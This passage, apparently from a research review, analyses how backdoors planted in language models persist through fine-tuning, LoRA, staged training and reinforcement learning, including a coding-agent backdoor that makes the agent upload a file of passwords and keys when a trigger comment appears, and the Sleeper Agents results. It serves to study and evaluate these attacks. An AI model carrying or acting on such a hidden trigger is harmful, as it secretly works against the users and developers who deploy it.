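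Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the released NeuBA and POR models on four datasets. AG's News, the only one with more than two classes, consists of short news items on four topics. The table gives the average LFR over five runs, first with one trigger in each text and then with three.

| Dataset | Classes | Training texts | Average words | NeuBA, one / three | POR, one / three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
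| SST-2 | 2 | 6,920 | 19 | 73.40 / 65.25 | 68.95 / 90.73 |
| HSOL | 2 | 5,823 | 14 | 79.81 / 64.08 | 11.21 / 68.49 |
| AG's News | 4 | 108,000 | 38 | 2.05 / 2.93 | 1.26 / 14.04 |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 2,604 | 695 | 0.98 / 0.45 | 0.24 / 17.46 |

Clean accuracy was at least 90 per cent throughout, so none of the rates come from a model that failed at its task. With one trigger, NeuBA worked on two datasets and POR on one.

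The number of classes cannot explain why the rates on AG's News are so low. A trigger that made the model guess at random would have an LFR of 25 per cent, but the NeuBA and POR triggers had LFRs near 2 per cent. When the same team trained a model without poisoned examples, a rare word flipped 0.89 per cent of AG's News texts. The NeuBA and POR triggers therefore hardly affected the model.

Chance in which classes the triggers mapped to can't explain the result either, because the average includes only triggers that mapped to the chosen class. Some runs may have had no such triggers, and the team doesn't say how it counted those runs. But even if four of NeuBA's five runs had counted as zero, the fifth would have had an LFR of only about 10 per cent.

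An attacker who knows the task can backdoor a four-class classifier. Cui and colleagues poisoned a tenth of the AG's News training data instead of a general checkpoint, and a rare word and an inserted sentence both reached 100 per cent attack success. That backdoor did not have to survive later fine-tuning, but the result shows that BERT can learn a trigger for one topic out of four. Both task-agnostic attacks failed on Ling-Spam, even though it has only two classes.

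The team attributes the failures to dataset size and text length, and describes SST-2 and HSOL as the smallest datasets with the shortest texts. Those two datasets do have the shortest texts, but Ling-Spam has the fewest training texts, so size can't explain the failure on Ling-Spam. Length is a weak explanation for AG's News, whose texts are only twice as long as those in SST-2. Each failure needs a separate explanation based on a single dataset.

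Shen and colleagues' results give some support to both. On Ling-Spam, their triggers needed 6.17 copies on average to change a prediction, and even the best of the five needed 2.85, so a test with one copy would usually fail. This also fits Cui and colleagues' finding that POR rose from 0.24 to 17.46 per cent when they inserted three triggers.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model on sets of 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers stayed about as effective after training on small sets and started to weaken at about 128,000 reviews, where "serendipity" and one emoticon had largely stopped working. At 512,000 reviews the attack no longer worked. Training for 25 passes over the same reviews weakened the attack much less, so new examples seem to matter more than repeated ones. AG's News has 108,000 texts, close to the size at which their triggers began to weaken, but their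 test on it, where coverage was high, used only 8,000 training texts.

Results from other attacks and other teams count against these explanations. BadPre kept its full effect after fine-tuning on MNLI, which has three classes and, by Devlin and colleagues' count, 392,000 training examples, so a large dataset does not erase every task-agnostic backdoor. Length is also an uncertain explanation, because the NeuBA rerun in *Patronus* reached 40.9 per cent on Ling-Spam.

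Extra triggers do not always help either. NeuBA did worse with three triggers on every dataset except AG's News, where it gained less than a point. If the three symbols in a text were different, they may have pulled the summary vector towards different classes.

The comparison between the two attacks is also uneven. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned POR in batches of 4 and NeuBA in batches of 32, with the same learning rate and number of passes, so the POR backdoor went through eight times as many updates. This may be why POR scored only 11.21 per cent on HSOL, little more than the 7.8 per cent that a rare word flipped without any poisoning.

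An evaluator could easily isolate the effect of the number of classes by keeping only two of the four AG's News topics, cutting both the two-topic and four-topic versions to the size of SST-2, and fine-tuning the same backdoored checkpoint on each. Text length and the number of updates would be the same for both, so a difference in LFR would come from the number of classes. Repeating the experiment at full size would show how much of the failure was due to the amount of training.

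### Damage and control

The *BadPre* attack has no target class. To create it, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) continued BERT's pre-training on text in which they had inserted triggers and replaced the correct answers for the hidden words with random words. The model learned to produce a misleading representation whenever a trigger was present. When they used antonyms instead of random words, the backdoor did not carry over to later tasks, perhaps because a word and its antonym fit the same contexts.

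Attacks like this are untargeted. The attacker wants the output to be wrong but doesn't choose the wrong answer. With two classes this makes little difference, since there is only one wrong answer. With other kinds of output, damage and control are separate achievements:

| Output | Damage | Control |
|---|---|---|
| One of several classes | Any wrong class | The class the attacker chose |
| A label for each word | The model misses or mislabels names | A chosen name disappears or gets a chosen label |
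| An answer taken from a passage | The answer matches the correct one less well | The model gives the attacker's answer |
| Free text | The text gets worse | A particular statement, refusal or action |

Chen and colleagues measure damage as a relative drop in score. They give clean and backdoored models the same triggered inputs, then divide the difference between the two scores by the clean model's score. Below are some of their results, with the trigger in the first part of any two-part input.

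| Task | Output | Clean model | Backdoored model | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 classes | 92.2 | 51.3 | 44% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2 classes | 90.1 | 50.5 | 44% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from, contradict or not settle another?) | 3 classes | 83.9 | 33.0 | 61% |
| CoNLL-2003 (which words are names?) | A label per word | 88.0 | 40.9 | 53% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | Part of the passage | 75.0 | 60.9 | 19% |

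More classes make an attack look stronger when it is measured by relative drop. The backdoored models scored about as well as random guessing on both SST-2 and MNLI, but guessing is right half the time on SST-2, which has two classes, and a third of the time on MNLI, which has three. A four-class model that fell from 94 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing would show a relative drop of 73 per cent. More classes therefore raise the relative drop but lower the LFR, so a comparison between tasks needs the score for guessing alongside either measure.

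An accuracy close to guessing is also ambiguous. The backdoored SST-2 model got 447 of the 872 sentences right, three more than it would have by calling every sentence positive. It may have guessed, which would give an LFR of 50 per cent towards either class. Or it may have given nearly every sentence the same label, which would give an LFR near 100 per cent towards that class. Later tests point to the second explanation. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, the BadPre trigger "mn" moved 95.60 per cent of SST-2 texts to "negative", and *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) reports a success rate of 99.1 per cent after fine-tuning on SST-2.

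An untargeted attack can still push a model towards one answer, as happened in another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. With a trigger, accuracy fell from 81.4 to 31.6 per cent. F1 fell to zero, which means that the model did not recognise a single true paraphrase and probably answered "no" every time. The attack would always work for someone trying to hide copied text from the model, but it would be useless to someone who wanted a "yes".

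### Names and answers

Entity recognition gives each word a label, such as "person", "place" or "not a name". It does not use the summary vector, so Shen and colleagues trained their trigger to change the vector of every word. They then fine-tuned the model on CoNLL-2003. With a trigger in the text, accuracy on names fell from 98.47 per cent to zero for one trigger and to 0.05 per cent for another. The drop in overall accuracy, from 99.71 to 73.13 per cent, understates this damage.

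The two results are consistent because most words are not names, and the model had labelled most of the names as ordinary words. The remaining 73 per cent is probably little more than the share of tokens that were ordinary words. An evaluator should therefore score the names separately, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor measure on Ling-Spam.

This backdoor would help someone get names past software that removes personal details from documents. The result doesn't show that an attacker could make the model label a person as a place, or hide one name and leave the rest. It also can't be compared directly with BadPre's 40.9 on the same dataset, because Chen and colleagues don't say which metric they used for this task.

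Question answering is usually scored by exact match, the share of answers identical to the correct one, and F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. A trigger in the first part of the input lowered BadPre's exact match from 71.0 to 55.7 per cent. A trigger in the second part lowered exact match from 71.2 to 50.6 and F1 from 74.2 to 56.1.

About half the questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. A model that always declined to answer would therefore score about 50 per cent on both measures. The result doesn't show that half the answers survived, and the trigger may have disabled the model almost completely. Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would settle this.

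Even if the model failed completely, the attacker would not necessarily control its answers. An attacker who wanted the model to name a particular company would need to count how often it did so and compare that with a clean model's count on the same questions. Shen and colleagues suggest that their attack on entity recognition could extend to question answering, but they did not test this.

### Tests since 2024

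More recent work has not closed this gap. *SynGhost* (2024) uses sentence structure as a task-agnostic trigger and notes that such backdoors still need to be extended to text generation. *Unmasking Backdoors* tests its defence against BadPre only on SST-2, although Chen and colleagues had tested the attack on ten tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* trains its models further on mathematics and code, but still measures the backdoor on SST-2. It therefore shows whether a backdoor survives training on harder tasks, but not whether it can control a model's outputs on those tasks.

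Defences have the same bias. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) says that most detection methods deal with sentence classification and are very hard to extend to entity recognition and question answering. It proposes a detector that works across all three. *Patronus* tests its defence on 15 models and nine tasks and detects at least 98.3 per cent of backdoors. However, it looks for the triggers in the general checkpoint, so its detection rate does not show how those triggers could affect a particular task.

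Backdoor tests are easier to score when they look for one specific action. Because a coding agent has a vast number of possible outputs, a clean agent would rarely take the attacker's chosen action by chance, and even a low success rate can be evidence of a working backdoor. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* measures the success rate on 100 partly completed coding tasks that contain the trigger and counts false activations on 100 matching tasks without it.

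## Tests under other training pipelines

The standard persistence test trains every weight of a BERT-sized model on one clean dataset for about three passes. Many developers in 2026 instead train only a small addition to a model with billions of parameters, or put a model through several stages of training on different tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the October 2026 study of coding agents, gives the example of Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor used more pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. These steps change the weights by different amounts and for different reasons, so a persistence rate measured on BERT may not apply to them.

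### Training a small addition to the model

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix W. LoRA, the most common kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, keeps W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA

If W is a d × d matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × d. The scale s is fixed. In the larger version of BERT, d is 1,024, so with r set to 8, LoRA trains 16,384 numbers per matrix instead of 1,048,576, or 1.6 per cent as many.

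Prompt-tuning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few vectors that the model takes as input along with the text. P-tuning v1 is similar but produces the vectors with a small extra network. P-tuning v2 supplies trained vectors to every layer and trains more parameters.

All four methods leave the attacker's weights in the finished classifier. Training can weaken the backdoor only by adding something that counteracts it, and clean data provide no direct training signal for this because they never contain the trigger.

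Zhao and colleagues compared these methods with full fine-tuning on the same SST-2 data, using checkpoints poisoned on IMDb. These are the LFRs after fine-tuning:

| Model | Trigger | Full | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.3 |
| | Inserted sentence | 68.2 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 95.9 |
| | Sentence structure | 67.9 | 79.3 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 80.8 |
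| RoBERTa-large | Rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 | 43.8 |
| | Inserted sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 66.3 |
| | Sentence structure | 58.5 | 71.1 | 80.6 | 72.7 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Rare word | 33.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| | Inserted sentence | 14.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| | Sentence structure | 47.2 | 70.9 | 95.1 | 87.0 | – |

All 33 results for parameter-efficient methods are higher than the full fine-tuning result in the same row, often by more than 50 points. When the attacker had the user's own data, the LFR after LoRA was between 97.9 and 100 per cent for every model and trigger. Zhao and colleagues did not measure a clean-model baseline. This hardly matters for rare-word triggers, which seldom flip labels in a clean sentiment model, but it makes the results for sentence-structure triggers harder to interpret.

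A user would see no sign of the backdoor in the clean scores. LLaMA with the rare-word backdoor scored 95.9 per cent on clean text after LoRA and 92.2 per cent after full fine-tuning. A user who chose LoRA, which takes less compute and was more accurate here, would have kept the backdoor at full strength.

The pattern also appears with four classes. Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT on AG's News and then fine-tuned it on clean data from the same collection. The LFR was 45.7 per cent for a rare-word trigger and 48.3 per cent for an inserted-sentence trigger after full fine-tuning, but above 99 per cent for both after LoRA.

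Full fine-tuning did not always remove backdoors. On CR, a set of customer reviews, it left LLaMA's rare-word backdoor with a 99.6 per cent success rate. CR is much smaller than SST-2, so the model probably went through far fewer updates.

On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, rare words and inserted sentences kept an LFR of at least 98.3 per cent in all three models after full fine-tuning. The missing baseline matters much more here because the target class was label 0, "unacceptable". Putting "mn" into a grammatical sentence makes it ungrammatical, so a model that changes its answer to "unacceptable" may be right. However, one BERT model that Luong and Chen trained on CoLA with a modified form of LoRA flipped only 4.9 per cent of sentences containing the rare word, which is some evidence against this explanation. Running the triggered sentences through an unpoisoned model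 would show how much of the CoLA result comes from the backdoor.

### Why LoRA leaves the trigger working

A common explanation is that LoRA has too few trainable parameters to overwrite a backdoor. Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the update matter more. They analyse a single layer that turns a text's vector into class scores. On a triggered text, the downloaded weights favour the attacker's class and the LoRA update may favour the correct one. The correct class wins if the scale s exceeds

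s* = [ρ_bd ÷ (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre ÷ σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the downloaded matrix and the LoRA update can stretch a vector. The other quantities are fractions of the greatest possible effect: ρ_bd is how strongly the trigger favours the attacker's class in the downloaded weights, ρ_cl is how strongly the update favours the correct class on clean text, and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can interfere with the update. The formula applies only when ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

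Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, the gap between ρ_cl and ρ_tr is also 0.5, and the downloaded matrix can stretch a vector 20 times as much as the update can. The update would then need a scale of 20. Luong and Chen's settings for BERT give a scale of 2.

(The published proof needs an upper limit on the backdoor's pull, but its stated assumption gives a lower one. Setting ρ_bd to 1, the largest possible pull, fixes this.)

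Their experiments support the idea of a threshold. When they multiplied a trained LoRA update in LLaMA by increasingly large factors, attack success stayed near its maximum and then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy fell too. They also found that LoRA updates are far smaller than the downloaded weights in every layer. But updates from full fine-tuning are usually small compared with those weights too, so comparing the two kinds of update would be more useful.

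The argument that LoRA has little left to learn when it starts from a poisoned checkpoint fits BERT better than LLaMA. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA poisoned on IMDb classified 51 per cent of SST-2 sentences correctly, which is about chance. Zhao and colleagues found that LoRA raised its accuracy to about 96 per cent, and the rare-word backdoor still worked every time. The checkpoint may already have encoded sentiment but assigned nearly every text the same label, in which case a small correction would have been enough.

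Luong and Chen also tested three LoRA variants, PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA. With BERT and a rare-word trigger, LFRs on SST-2 were 35 to 56 per cent with these variants, compared with 77.6 per cent with full fine-tuning. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, LFRs were at least 99.9 per cent for all three. The comparison with full fine-tuning is weak because Luong and Chen copied the figures for full fine-tuning and ordinary LoRA from Zhao and colleagues, but reported the best of several runs for their own methods.

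The same problem affects their proposed remedy, RoRA, which strengthens the LoRA update and steers it away from the main directions of the downloaded weights. It reduced BERT's rare-word LFR on SST-2 to 7.5 per cent. In LLaMA, the LFR was 2.3 per cent when one setting was 0.1 and 54.1 per cent when it was 0.05. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the LFR, so they can't tell which setting to use or which run went best.

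The advice to train all the weights reverses when the user's data is poisoned. *SCOUT* (2025), a study of defences against poisoned training data, reports higher attack success with full fine-tuning than with parameter-efficient methods. In that case, the user's training creates the backdoor, and changing more weights lets the model learn it more thoroughly. Users therefore have to decide whether they trust the checkpoint or the dataset less.

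### Larger generative models as classifiers

A developer can turn a generative model into a classifier by adding an output layer, as is done with BERT, or by training the model to write a label such as "positive" or "negative". An added layer starts from random values, so it produces large errors at first, and correcting them also changes the layers underneath. Training the model to write labels needs no new layer, so it may begin with smaller updates and leave more of the backdoor in place. An evaluator could check this by fine-tuning one poisoned checkpoint both ways on the same examples.

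Model size alone does not predict whether a backdoor will survive full fine-tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' rare-word tests on SST-2, three fully fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters had LFRs of 33.7 per cent (LLaMA), 32.8 per cent (MPT) and 98.6 per cent (Vicuna). Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with the same architecture and extra training on conversations, so either that training matters a great deal or results vary widely between runs. When LoRA was used instead, the backdoor worked every time in all three models.

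In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (December 2025), simple backdoors faded more in the larger models. This trend may have little to do with size, because the models also differed in trigger length and model family. The trigger had 3 tokens in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 15 in the 1-billion model and 10 in the 1.5-billion model, and the 1-billion model is from the LLaMA3.2 family, while the other two are from Qwen2.5.

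### Sentiment first, then mathematics and code

Training in stages gives a backdoor more chances to fade, but it can also protect it. Developers usually want to keep a model's existing skills, so they choose methods that preserve the weights behind them, which can preserve the backdoor too.

After the attacker had finished, the December 2025 study trained its models in two stages of three passes each. The first stage used 5,000 clean SST-2 examples, and the second used 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 467 programming tasks from MBPP. The first stage was light compared with the BERT tests, since three passes over the larger version of SST-2 include more than 13 times as many examples.

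For every attack except BadEdit, success means the model refuses to answer. Each cell gives the attack success rate at release, after the sentiment stage, and after the mathematics and code stage.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 / 70 / under 30 | 87 / 4 / 2 | 46 / 0 / 0 |
| BadNet-CE, with a trigger chosen to be easy to learn | 100 / 91 / 15 | 100 / 77 / 29 | 100 / 4 / 17 |
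| BadEdit | 69 / 48 / 51 | 49 / 53 / 55 | 53 / 54 / 52 |
| P-Trojan, with a trigger chosen to survive clean training | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The second stage removed most of what was left of BadNet-CE in the two smaller models, but in the largest model the backdoor's success rate rose from 4 to 17 per cent. The rates are whole numbers, so the test probably used 100 prompts. If so, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. A low rate after one stage therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, and evaluators should measure the rate after every stage.

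The second stage was not purely mathematics and code. For the two larger models, the researchers added 2,000 clean SST-2 examples to preserve the models' skill at sentiment, so more than a quarter of the training examples came from the poisoned task. They also tried other approaches with P-Trojan in the 1.5-billion model:

| Second stage | Attack success | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
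|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no sentiment data | 67 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with sentiment data | 100 | 87.8 | 41.0 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 58.2 | 9.8 |

P-Trojan's perfect score in this model therefore depended on how the user trained it. The researchers argue that training methods that preserve the sentiment skill also preserve the backdoor, because P-Trojan ties the two together. The results fit this explanation, but freezing weights also protects a backdoor by limiting what training can change. The poor programming score suggests this model changed too little to learn the new task.

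Reversing the stages made little difference to P-Trojan. Its success rate was 99 per cent after training on mathematics and code, then 98 per cent after training on sentiment data. The researchers ran this test only on P-Trojan, which had hardly faded in the original order either. An attack that does fade, such as BadNet-CE, would have been a better test of whether order matters.

P-Trojan also worked every time after a backdoored model was fine-tuned on SST-5, which has five levels of sentiment. In another test, which used GSM8K problems instead of film reviews, the backdoor worked on 100 per cent of them after both stages, so the attack can survive on a task with open-ended answers. But a fixed refusal is easy to produce, and the test doesn't show that an attacker could make the model give a particular wrong answer to each problem.

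The study reports that P-Trojan preserves ordinary performance, but the evidence is mixed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After both stages, the poisoned model solved 41 per cent of the GSM8K problems and an unpoisoned one solved 59 per cent, a gap that a user comparing the two would have noticed. When the stages were reversed, the poisoned model solved 58 per cent, so the low score may come from one bad run.

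### Supervised fine-tuning of coding agents

The October 2026 study tested language-model agents that edit files and run commands to fix software bugs. Its backdoor makes the agent upload a file of passwords and keys when a certain comment appears in the code.

The researchers gave the agent 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and let it produce one response to each, always choosing its most probable next token. They counted a response as a success only if it contained a correctly formed command to upload the right file to the attacker's address, not if it merely mentioned the upload. This test may miss weaker traces of the backdoor. An agent that would run the malicious command one time in five scores zero on a task if another action is more likely, but real systems often choose tokens with some randomness, so the agent could still run the command there.

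The developer's supervised fine-tuning consisted of 3,000 updates in batches of eight, or almost five passes through 5,000 recordings of successful work. Reinforcement learning followed, with 150 updates. These are the attack success rates, with the trigger at a random position:

| Model | Backdoor | At release | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Basic | 100 | 8 | 7 |
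| | Strengthened | – | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | Basic | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| | Strengthened | – | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | Basic | 100 | 7 | 8 |
| | Strengthened | – | 37 | 36 |

PersistBD, the study's method for making a backdoor more durable, produced the strengthened versions. During reinforcement learning, no agent uploaded the file in the 100 matching tasks without the trigger. At release, though, the strengthened 7-billion-parameter model uploaded the file on 5 per cent of inputs without the trigger.

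Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the basic backdoor in all three models. The result for the largest model is weaker evidence about realistic attacks, because a developer who checked the download against the original would probably have rejected it. The model solved 101 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair, before the attacker planted the backdoor and 20 afterward.

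The rates also varied with how the researchers divided their data. In an earlier version of the experiment, where some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, the basic backdoor kept 40 per cent success in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 and 8 per cent in the stricter test. An attacker with data closer to the developer's might well do better. But very few complete recordings appeared in both the poisoning and fine-tuning data, so other differences between the runs may also have contributed to the higher rates.

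Under the earlier division, P-Trojan's success rate was only 52 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, far below its results in the December 2025 study. The basic backdoor's rate was 40 per cent, and with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. An attack that survives sentiment and mathematics training almost perfectly can evidently lose half its effect in a coding agent.

### Why some backdoors survive more training

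A rate of 100 per cent at release does not show how firmly the model has learned the backdoor. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model gives the malicious response a high probability. If g_b is the gradient of that loss, g_c is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η is the learning rate, one small step of clean training changes L to approximately

L − η(g_b · g_c)

Fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor if the gradients of the fine-tuning loss and the backdoor loss point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it if they oppose each other, the conflict that Kurita and colleagues described in 2020. If the backdoor loss is very low before fine-tuning, the backdoor can weaken somewhat and still produce the malicious response.

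The October 2026 study measured the effects of backdoor strength and of compatibility between the clean and backdoor gradients. Among versions of the 7-billion-parameter model whose two gradients were nearly unrelated, the weakest backdoors kept 23 per cent success after supervised fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95 per cent. Among models with similarly strong backdoors, success generally rose as the gradients became more compatible. The formula describes only one small step, but both gradients change during thousands of updates.

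*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* gives another reason to distrust the attack success rate at release. The researchers planted a language-switching backdoor in three ways, and each version worked almost perfectly at first. The three then faded at different speeds during further clean pre-training. One weakened faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when the researchers measured it. The researchers tested only these three cases and drew no general rule from them.

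### What reinforcement learning changed

During reinforcement learning, the agent attempted each task four times. An attempt earned full marks for fixing the fault and partial marks for a change that resembled the known solution. Training then made the agent more likely to repeat the choices in its higher-scoring attempts.

This could remove a backdoor if the agent's malicious actions lowered its score. But the developer's tasks did not contain the trigger, so nothing prompted the agent to upload the file and lose marks for it. Even if the trigger had appeared, the upload would have lowered the score only when it interfered with the repair.

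The weights may also have barely changed. The learning rate was 100 times smaller than in supervised fine-tuning, with a twentieth as many updates. The optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the largest likely total movement was about 2,000 times smaller. The study doesn't establish why the backdoor survived. A useful control would be to run 150 updates of supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. If the backdoor survived equally well, its survival in the study would be weak evidence for any effect of reinforcement learning itself.

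Attack success rose after reinforcement learning in some tests. With the trigger at the first possible position, the basic backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model went from 6 to 12 successes in 100, a change small enough to be chance. Under the earlier data split, success in the 7-billion-parameter model rose more, from 51 to 70 per cent. Random variation in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain this larger rise, but only repeated training runs would show whether reinforcement learning regularly strengthens a backdoor.

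Backdoors also survived reinforcement learning in two earlier experiments that the study describes. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), backdoors that made a model write insecure code survived training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), training that rewarded agents for completing tasks improved their work but left attack success almost unchanged. Backdoors survived under different rewards, so the result is not peculiar to one experiment, although none of these tests involved a sentiment, toxicity or spam classifier.

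### Old examples and fresh ones

The researchers also continued supervised fine-tuning on the basic 7-billion-parameter model to test whether more training would eliminate the remaining attack success. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings reduced it only from 20 to 17 per cent.

They continued training from a point near the end of that run, once with the same recordings and once with 4,871 recordings the model had not seen. Attack success stayed at 16 per cent throughout 800 more updates with the same recordings, but fell to 2 per cent after 3,100 updates with the new ones.

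The result agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding on Amazon reviews that new examples weaken a backdoor more than repeated ones. A model that already fits its training data makes small errors on that data, so more passes produce small gradients. New examples produce larger errors and change more of the weights.

The comparison doesn't prove that novelty was the cause. The fresh recordings showed failed attempts to fix software, while the original ones showed successful attempts, and imitating failures may have changed the agent in other ways. The researchers did not check whether the agent could still do its job afterwards. Using fresh recordings of successful work, with the same number of updates in both runs, would isolate the effect of novelty much better.

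Even two successes in 100 could matter, because a coding agent may handle thousands of files, and an attacker who can place the trigger in many of them needs only one upload to work.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is no well-documented public case of an attacker exploiting a backdoor in the weights of a text classifier that an organisation was using. The evidence on persistence comes from laboratory experiments.

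News reports about "malicious models" often concern executable code in model files rather than backdoors in the weights. Some model files, such as those in Python's pickle format, can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. That code can steal data or install other software before the model processes any text, so later fine-tuning offers no protection. Security software can search for such code, and the safetensors format prevents the problem by storing weights without executable code.

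Neither measure stops a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of ordinary numbers. The backdoor acts only through the model's output, which in a spam filter is a wrong label. An agent that can run commands can output an instruction to send away a file, and the damage may closely resemble that from malicious code.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A company that finds spam in an inbox will usually assume its filter made an ordinary mistake, and it has no list of triggers to test. But attackers also have easier options. A spammer can keep rewording a message until it gets through, without persuading a company to build its filter on a particular checkpoint.

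*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, files that contain only the small trained addition to a model. Users often merge an adapter into a model and deploy the result after little more than a quick check. The study shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. If the user does no more training, the relevant figure is the backdoor's success rate at release.

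Researchers could start collecting field evidence by running Kurita and colleagues' vocabulary scan on the most-downloaded public classifiers. They would need to report how many models they scanned and any suspicious ones they found. A clean result would rule out only backdoors with single-word triggers.
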